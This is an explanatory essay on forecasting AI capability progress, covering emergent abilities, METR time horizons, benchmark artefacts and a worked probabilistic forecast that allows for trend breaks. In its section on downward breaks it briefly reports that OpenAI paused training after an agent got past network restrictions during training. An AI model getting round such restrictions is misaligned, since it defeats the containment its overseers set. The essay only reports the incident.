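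The rise took less than six months, but nobody can say how many years early it was, because the test was new and had no earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) excludes cases where a measure first rises from zero, because any such rise is infinitely far ahead of the past rate. A benchmark designed to be too hard for current models is close to such a case, since scores start near zero.

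Scores like these can also come from an ability that improves steadily. Epoch's mathematics index uses a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose that a is 1, every question is equally hard and ability rises by two units at a time. Starting five units below the difficulty, the score goes from 0.7% to 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. The gains in ability are equal, but the score rises by 4 points at first and by 46 points near the middle.

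To apply this to ARC-AGI-3, an analyst can convert each score p into *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), which rise linearly with ability if the formula holds. The three scores become −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. They rose by 4.5 units in about four months and then by 1.4 units in about six weeks, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. A straight line through the first two log-odds predicts a September score of about 66%, while a line through the first two percentages predicts about 40%. The actual score was 62.7%.

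The match is suggestive, but it uses only three points, the models came from two companies, and the scale was chosen after the results were known. The scores are consistent with fast, steady improvement, but also with sudden gains that happened to average out. They also don't show what was happening before March, when nobody was measuring.

Tasks with many steps create another kind of threshold. If a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 0.5% of such tasks. At 95% per step it finishes 8%, and at 99% it finishes 61%.

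### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on sums with two- and three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply.

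Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in ability often come from how answers are scored. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they measured how far GPT-3's answers were from the correct ones, performance improved smoothly with model size. In a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of them all-or-nothing. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

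One answer to them is that all-or-nothing scoring often matches what people need, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Another is that some thresholds remain even when the score gives partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which compared models by how well they predict text instead of by their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain value.

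Later work looked for early signs that an ability was about to appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. They measured how that scale changed with the amount of extra training, and in some cases could use this to predict the scale at which the ability would appear without it. The models they used had as little as a quarter of the computing power needed to reach that scale. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models from different random starting points. On some tasks, each copy either largely succeeded or largely failed, and the share that succeeded changed gradually with model size. A developer who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump.

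Schaeffer and his co-authors have the better argument that a sharp rise in a score need not mean anything sudden happened inside the model. But that is little help to someone forecasting the all-or-nothing score itself. Forecasters can use a smooth measure to anticipate a jump only if they track it in advance and know what level corresponds to success. These studies also mostly compare models of different sizes, whereas successive commercial models differ in training methods and data as well.

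### METR's time horizons

METR's main measure is the 50% *time horizon*, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives several doubling times for the best models.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The periods overlap, so the slower overall rate already includes the fast recent years. The shortest period also has the fewest models. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, or eightfold growth a year. The UK's AI Security Institute found 4.2 months for the version of the measure that requires 80% reliability. Using the older version of METR's test, Epoch had found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, much smaller than the January table suggests. The analyses all show that growth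 became faster, but they differ on how much.

No single model caused the change. In Epoch's copy of the older data, the largest step between records since the start of 2024 came in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached a horizon of 289 minutes, five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 162. If the record doubles every seven months, Opus 4.5 was almost six months early. If it doubles every four months, Opus 4.5 was about three months early. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so its true horizon could be shorter than the previous record.

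That range is so wide because METR has few very long tasks. A model that completes nearly all the tasks must have a long horizon, but the results can't show how long. In spring 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model at 20 hours and one at 100 hours might get similar results, so the test could miss a jump between them. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% reduction is equivalent to nearly six weeks of progress.

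### Changes in the test that look like changes in AI

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence up to 12 August 2026, using 62 selected AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. According to Costa, the same model's score can rise or fall with changes in the version of the test, the instructions, the computing budget or the method of marking.

Seven models had results on both the old and new versions of METR's test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of seven months on the old version would be 5.8 months on the new one for the same models. An analyst who combined early models' results from the old version with later models' results from the new one would therefore see a false acceleration. The revision can't explain all of METR's speed-up, because the 196-day and 89-day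 figures both come from the new version.

Joining different benchmarks is harder. Costa compared six models that took both MMLU and its successor, MMLU-Pro, and found that MMLU-Pro behaves like a uniformly harder test if scores are in log-odds. In percentages, a 10-point difference between two models on MMLU corresponds to about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. Whether progress seems to speed up when researchers switch tests therefore depends partly on the scale. With so few models in common, the comparisons could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more, and detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 23 to 31 models.

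A change of harness can produce a larger apparent jump than a new version of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize obtained that figure with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. On the same day, it obtained 62.7% with the standard harness. MindStudio, a software company, attributes the whole gap to how the two harnesses handle memory. In log-odds, the change of harness adds 6.4 units, compared with 5.8 for all the progress between March and September on the standard harness. Log-odds are very sensitive near 100%, so a score of 99% instead of 99.9% would reduce the 6.4 to 4.1. Someone who compared the launch score with 99.9% would credit the newer model with a large gain that came from the harness.

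Tests can also hide jumps when scores are already near the maximum. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which has 43 problems in its corrected version. That leaves one problem unsolved, so even a far better model could gain only about two percentage points.

Faults in a single testing programme could also affect much of the record. METR's latest time-horizon test supplied 73% of the measurements in Costa's audit, and results from the same set of tasks don't independently confirm one another. The audit is a preprint with one author and a hand-picked sample, and it didn't test for jumps. It gives reasons to check a sudden change before believing it, but it doesn't show that the 2024 change was an artefact.

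### Jump, change of slope or neither

| Measure | Verdict | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings, 1984–2018 | Neither, apart from a four-year step in 2008 | New hardware caused part of the step |
| ImageNet error rate, 2012 | Jump of three to six years | Only two earlier contests |
| Epoch index, 2024 | Change of slope, probably with a jump of under a year | Points may not represent equal gains in ability |
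| Epoch index, August 2025 to September 2026 | Neither | Wide ranges around each score |
| METR time horizons, since 2024 | Change of slope | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| Epoch's mathematics index | Change of slope with a jump | Developers trained models for such problems |
| WeirdML | Neither | About a year of earlier data |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Jump in the score, unknown for ability | No earlier trend |

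On the Epoch index, the steeper slope has contributed more than the jump. If the best models had stayed on the trend for non-reasoning models, the record in September 2026 would have been about 145 instead of 167. That 22-point gap equals more than three years of progress at the old rate. The jump in September 2024 accounts for about 5 of those points, and nearly all the rest accumulated afterwards.

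## Adding a rate of surprise to an AI forecast

A forecaster who extends the recent slope of AI progress assumes that nothing like the change of 2024 will happen again before the forecast's date. They can allow for another change in six steps:

1. State the outcome so that anyone can check it.
2. Extend the trend to the date.
3. Measure how far the same method missed in the past over the same length of time.
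4. Use a distribution with heavier tails than the normal curve.
5. Add the chance of a break in the trend.
6. Write down which results would change the estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long METR's longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, and the worked forecast uses the same question. Its dates, starting value and growth rate are real, but the size of past errors and the probabilities are illustrative.

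### The outcome and the trend

METR finds a model's 80% time horizon by testing it on software tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that rate is 80%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. The outcome to forecast is METR publishing an 80% horizon of at least 14 hours by 31 December 2026.

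Costa argues that a forecast like this should also name the version of the test, the software around the model and the computing budget. It also needs a rule for missing results, which could void the question if METR publishes no estimate, because METR may be unable to measure a horizon this long. The preview of Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, a ratio of five or more. At that ratio, a model with an 80% horizon of 14 hours would have a 50% horizon of at least 70 hours, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

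Training compute might seem a better basis for a trend than the calendar, but Costa found only 7 of 62 AI systems with both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. The worked forecast therefore uses time. METR's January table gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 for the 50% horizon, and the example assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate. There are 255 days between 20 April and 31 December, so the trend gives

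1.5 × 2^(255/131) = 5.8 hours.

Fourteen hours is about 1.28 doublings higher, which would put AI 167 days ahead of the trend.

The median expert on the panel expected only 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. That is close to METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019 and much longer than its estimate for the period since 2023.

### Measuring past errors

The usual error range around a trend line shows how well the line fits its own data. An *empirical prediction interval* is based on the method's errors when predicting data it hasn't seen. The forecaster picks an earlier date, extends the trend by 255 days using only what had been published by then, and records the error. After repeating this for many dates, the forecaster sorts the errors and places them around the new forecast. With 20 errors, dropping the highest and the lowest leaves a range of roughly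 90%.

This works well for the middle of the range but poorly for the ends. If past and future errors come from the same process, the chance that the next one exceeds all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). METR's series since 2019 contains only about ten separate periods of 255 days, so that chance is about 9%. Ten errors can't show whether an outcome has a probability of 3% or 0.3%. Starting a new test every week would produce hundreds of errors but add little information, because the test periods would overlap so much.

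The forecaster can therefore estimate the width of the distribution from past errors but has to get the shape of its tails from elsewhere. Suppose half of the past errors were smaller than 0.38 doublings in either direction. The middle half of a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom extends 0.765 scale units on each side of the center, so one scale unit is 0.38 / 0.765 ≈ 0.5 doublings. Fourteen hours is then about 2.5 scale units above the trend.

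People who ask an AI model for a range also need to check how often its past ranges were right. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested how often models' 90% intervals contained the true number. The rate was 79.1% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. If the errors followed a normal curve, Gemini's intervals would need to be 1.3 times as wide to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's 1.9 times.

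### An AI forecast tested on past data

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of predicting benchmark scores. The method they went on to use has two steps. It first predicts a leading model's *Elo rating*, which comes from people's votes between pairs of AI answers, and then converts the rating into a score:

Elo = c × date + d

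score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m × Elo + n))).

The letters c, d, m and n stand for numbers fitted to past data. The second formula gives an S-shaped curve, so a predicted score can't exceed 100%.

To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. The method based on Elo had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models. One based on a summary of benchmark scores did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but the data for it were often missing. Predicting scores directly from the date gave an error of 12.5 points.

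They then made forecasts for January 2026. The results come from the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI scored.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low, or 1.7 times the typical error when they tested their method on past data. Their RE-Bench forecast was 0.40 too low on a scale that they assumed would end at 1.67. That is 24% of the scale, or 2.5 times the typical error, although this forecast was for models with only simple supporting software. They had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the gains from letting models reason for longer. But their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

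Three related results aren't enough to tell whether the method is calibrated. But two of the three errors were well above the typical size, which suggests that errors on past data understate future ones. The tests also used different benchmarks from the forecasts.

A successful test on past data can also be weak evidence. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts how many AI models will exceed various amounts of training compute. Its 90% intervals contained all 12 of the yearly counts checked from 2020 to 2023, and the paper calls this considerable evidence that the intervals for future years will hold. But four of the 12 counts were zeros that the method had predicted with certainty. If the other eight were independent, a method that was right exactly 90% of the time would get all eight right 43% of the time.

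### Adding heavier tails and a break

An outcome at least 2.5 units above the trend has a probability of 0.6% on the normal curve and about 4% on a Student-t curve with 3 degrees of freedom. The scientific measurements Bailey studied had tails about as heavy as the Student-t curve's, and nothing suggests that AI forecasts have lighter ones.

The example uses 3% instead of the full 4% because it accounts for breaks in the trend separately. Some of the largest past errors probably came from breaks, so using 4% would count those breaks twice. A 3% probability corresponds to a curve with between 4 and 5 degrees of freedom.

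A *break* here means a lasting change in the rate of progress or a sudden step away from the trend. If p is the chance of an upward break before the date, then

chance of the outcome = (1 − p) × chance if the trend holds + p × chance after a break.

With a 15% chance of a break and a 50% chance of reaching 14 hours after one, this gives

0.85 × 3% + 0.15 × 50% = 2.55% + 7.5% = about 10%.

Three-quarters of the total comes from the possibility of a break.

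AI's own record gives a figure close to the 15%. The Epoch index had one clear change of slope in the four years to December 2025, and at that rate the chance of a change in 255 days is 16%. But a rate based on one event is very uncertain. The method used for broken encryption schemes gives a 95% interval of 2% to 56% for that chance.

The 50% depends on how large the break is and when it happens. If progress becomes twice as fast, the horizon will reach 14 hours by the end of the year only if the change happens by about 17 July, a third of the way through the period. If progress becomes four times as fast, the change can happen as late as early November. A break of unknown size and timing might therefore be enough about half the time.

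### How each input changes the answer

| Change to the worked forecast | Chance of 14 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Normal curve if the trend holds (0.6%) | 8% |
| Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom (4%) | 11% |
| 2% chance of a break | 4% |
| 30% chance of a break | 17% |
| 56% chance of a break | 29% |
| 20% chance of the outcome after a break | 6% |
| 80% chance of the outcome after a break | 15% |
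| Doubling time of 89 days instead of 131 | 30% |
| Doubling time of 196 days instead of 131 | 8% |

The shape of the tails matters much less once the forecast includes a break. Switching from the normal curve to the Student-t multiplies the probability by seven without a break, but only raises the total from 8% to 11% with one.

The choice of trend matters more. All three doubling times come from the same METR table, and the fastest brings the trend value to 10.9 hours, so that 14 hours is an ordinary result. A forecaster who spends a day choosing between tail shapes and a minute choosing the period for the trend has spent the time badly. (The last two rows keep the chance after a break at 50%. It would really be higher with the faster trend and lower with the slower one.)

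### What would change the estimate

A forecaster should decide in advance how to react to new results, because surprises are easy to explain away afterwards. METR provided a test of this on 8 May, when it published the 3.1-hour result for Mythos. That was 0.9 doublings above the trend, which implied about 1.65 hours by then.

Restarting the trend from the new record would raise the year-end forecast from 5.8 to 10.9 hours, which is probably too large a change to base on one uncertain measurement. Moving the trend line up by half the gap gives 7.9 hours. The chance of reaching 14 hours without a break in the trend then rises from 3% to about 8%.

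The result also makes a break more likely. If a score this high is four times as likely after a break as without one, the odds of a break rise from 15 to 85 to 60 to 85, or 41%. The total is then

0.59 × 8% + 0.41 × 50% = about 25%.

The factor of four is a guess. A cautious forecaster would choose a smaller factor, because part of the gap may come from a delay in measurement. The trend uses models' release dates, but the record changes only when METR publishes.

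Results that don't appear on METR's chart could also matter. In a study by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters thought a large acceleration of AI research would look more likely if AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. They didn't think scores above the human level on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would be informative, because many of them already expected AI to reach the maximum by 2027. AI passed the human level on that test in 2025, which by their own account should have changed their expectations little.

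Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for rethinking long timelines: an AI system completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Companies would have to report the extent of this automation themselves, and Sarma and colleagues note that competition discourages them from sharing it.

Forecasters may want an AI model's help with this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions, about how likely one event is if another happens, among those that AI forecasters have yet to show they can answer well. One such question is the chance of reaching 14 hours after a break.

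### The cost of a higher probability

Raising a forecast from 3% to 10% improves it only if such outcomes happen often enough, and we can calculate how often with the *logarithmic score*. A forecaster who gave an event the probability p scores ln(p) if it happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

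If the event happens, the forecaster who said 10% does better than the one who said 3% by

ln(0.10 / 0.03) = 1.204.

If it doesn't, the one who said 10% does worse by

ln(0.97 / 0.90) = 0.075.

The higher forecast pays if the event happens more often than 0.075 / (1.204 + 0.075), or about 6% of the time.

| True rate of such events | Effect on the total score of saying 10% instead of 3%, over 100 questions |
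|---|---|
| 1% | −6.2 |
| 3% | −3.7 |
| 6% | About zero |
| 10% | +5.3 |
| 15% | +11.7 |

It takes many questions to find out whether the higher number was right. When comparing rates of 10% and 3%, the results will favour the true rate by 20 to 1 after an average of about 57 independent questions if that rate is 10%, and about 82 if it is 3%.

The score also penalises a range that is too narrow more than one that is too wide. If errors follow a normal curve and a forecaster is choosing between two widths that differ by a factor of 1.5, using the wider range when the narrower one is right loses 0.13 per question, while the opposite mistake loses 0.22. This favours widening the range somewhat when in doubt, but not so far that it becomes useless, because the loss keeps growing as the range widens.

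A forecaster who calls an event impossible gives it a probability of zero. If the event happens, the forecaster's logarithmic score is minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it.

### Breaks in the downward direction

AI progress can also fall short of forecasts. Even in 2025, some forecasters expected more progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench than occurred, according to AI Futures Project.

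People can slow progress deliberately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned training run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

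OpenAI began a longer pause in September. It said it would stop all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models after an agent got past network restrictions during training, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

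A two-week pause has little effect on a trend. If every company had lost 14 days, the year-end value in the worked forecast would be 7% lower. If every company had stopped on 25 September and not resumed, the trend would have ended at 3.5 hours instead of 5.8. But these pauses affected individual companies, and a record depends only on the leading company. A shelved model might even set the record if METR tested it before release.

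Governments could impose a wider stop. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel forecast when a major government would restrict the release of a model. A forecaster could use the panel's answer as the probability of one kind of downward break in the mixture.

Supply limits would probably act more slowly, because companies order chips and build power plants and data centres years ahead. If half of the progress comes from growing computing power and that growth stopped at once, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 to 262 days and the year-end value would fall to 2.9 hours. Such a sudden halt is unlikely within eight months, but it deserves more weight in a ten-year forecast, which assumes that spending and the supply of chips and electricity will all keep growing.

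A downward break can't move the record as far as an upward one, because a record can't fall unless someone corrects it. An outcome 2.5 units below the trend is 2.4 hours. Halving the rate of progress for the whole period wouldn't keep the record that low, so progress would have to stop almost completely by about 20 July. A forecaster in April might give a downward break a 10% chance and, if one happened, a 20% chance of a result that low. Together with the 3% chance if the trend holds, the total is about 5%, half the chance of an outcome equally far above the trend. After 8 May the chance was practically zero, because the record had already reached 3.1 hours.

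The panel's longer forecasts already include a large slowdown. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster's year was 2028 and the public's was 2037. If the record doubled every 131 days, it would reach eight hours in early March 2027. Reaching eight hours only at the end of 2030 would imply a doubling time of nearly two years. Anyone who starts from the experts' dates and then pushes them later to account for supply limits may be counting the same slowdown twice.

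### Whether past technologies are a guide to AI

Everything so far relies on the assumption that past breaks and past errors are informative about AI. Not everyone accepts this, and those who do disagree about which past cases to use.

AI Impacts argued for a low starting rate in 2018, when it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress in the whole history of technology. It looked for reasons to expect such a jump around the development of AGI and found none compelling, though it called the question open. Many of the proposed reasons also apply to other technologies. For example, one proposed reason is that a company could run a huge number of copies of its first AGI. But nearly all software is easy to copy, and copying it rarely causes a sudden leap because a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse.

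AI Impacts gave a similar reply to the idea that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm that someone could find all at once. It noted that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. It also did not accept that AGI might start at a high level on some measure that nobody had tracked. It argued that if the measure was important, some older and broader one, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump too.

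The best reply to AI Impacts is that years of progress are the wrong unit for a field this fast. The historical rate of 0.1% a year for 100-year jumps may be correct but useless for a forecast in which 167 days is a surprise. Forecasters who want to use old technologies should compare multiples, such as by counting how often a record suddenly doubled or tripled relative to its trend.

A deeper disagreement is about which reference class to use. Some people compare AI with evolution instead of with ships and bridges. They argue that humans became far more successful than other apes in a short time by evolutionary standards, so machines might leap ahead as they approach human ability. AI Impacts answered that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans are now good at, whereas AI researchers aim at them directly, and that language and shared knowledge may explain more of human success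 than individual intelligence does. This is a good answer for abilities that researchers train for, but a weaker one for abilities that appear as by-products of training on text, as some of the emergent abilities did.

Others say that AI has no useful precedent. If so, a high probability of a jump is as hard to justify as a low one. The practical response is to use the record of past AI forecasts where one exists. An error of one doubling in 255 days is the same kind of event as the one in the worked forecast, so using it doesn't require deciding whether AI resembles the steamship. But this record covers only a few years and contains no case of AGI, so it is much better evidence about next year's benchmarks than about AGI.

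The strongest reason to treat AI differently is that, unlike steamships, it can help with its own research, so each improvement could make the next one come sooner. AI Impacts replied that positive feedback is common but very rarely becomes fast enough to dominate. Anyone who expects AI to be an exception therefore needs evidence that its feedback loop is unusually fast and persistent.

That reply puts the burden of proof in the right place, but researchers can now test whether that burden is met by measuring how much of the work AI does and how much faster the whole process becomes. AI can do much of the work without speeding up research much. If AI does half of the work three times as fast and people do the other half at the old speed, research overall becomes only 1.5 times as fast. In the worked forecast, an immediate speedup of that size would raise the year-end value from 5.8 to 11.4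 hours, still below 14. If AI made all of the work three times as fast, the horizon could reach 14 hours even if the change came as late as early October.

Over eight months, a sceptic who gives a break a 2% chance gets a total of 4%, and a believer who gives it a 30% chance gets 17%. The gap grows with the length of the forecast. If the rates stay constant, the sceptic should put the chance of at least one break within ten years at 25%, and the believer should put it at 99%.
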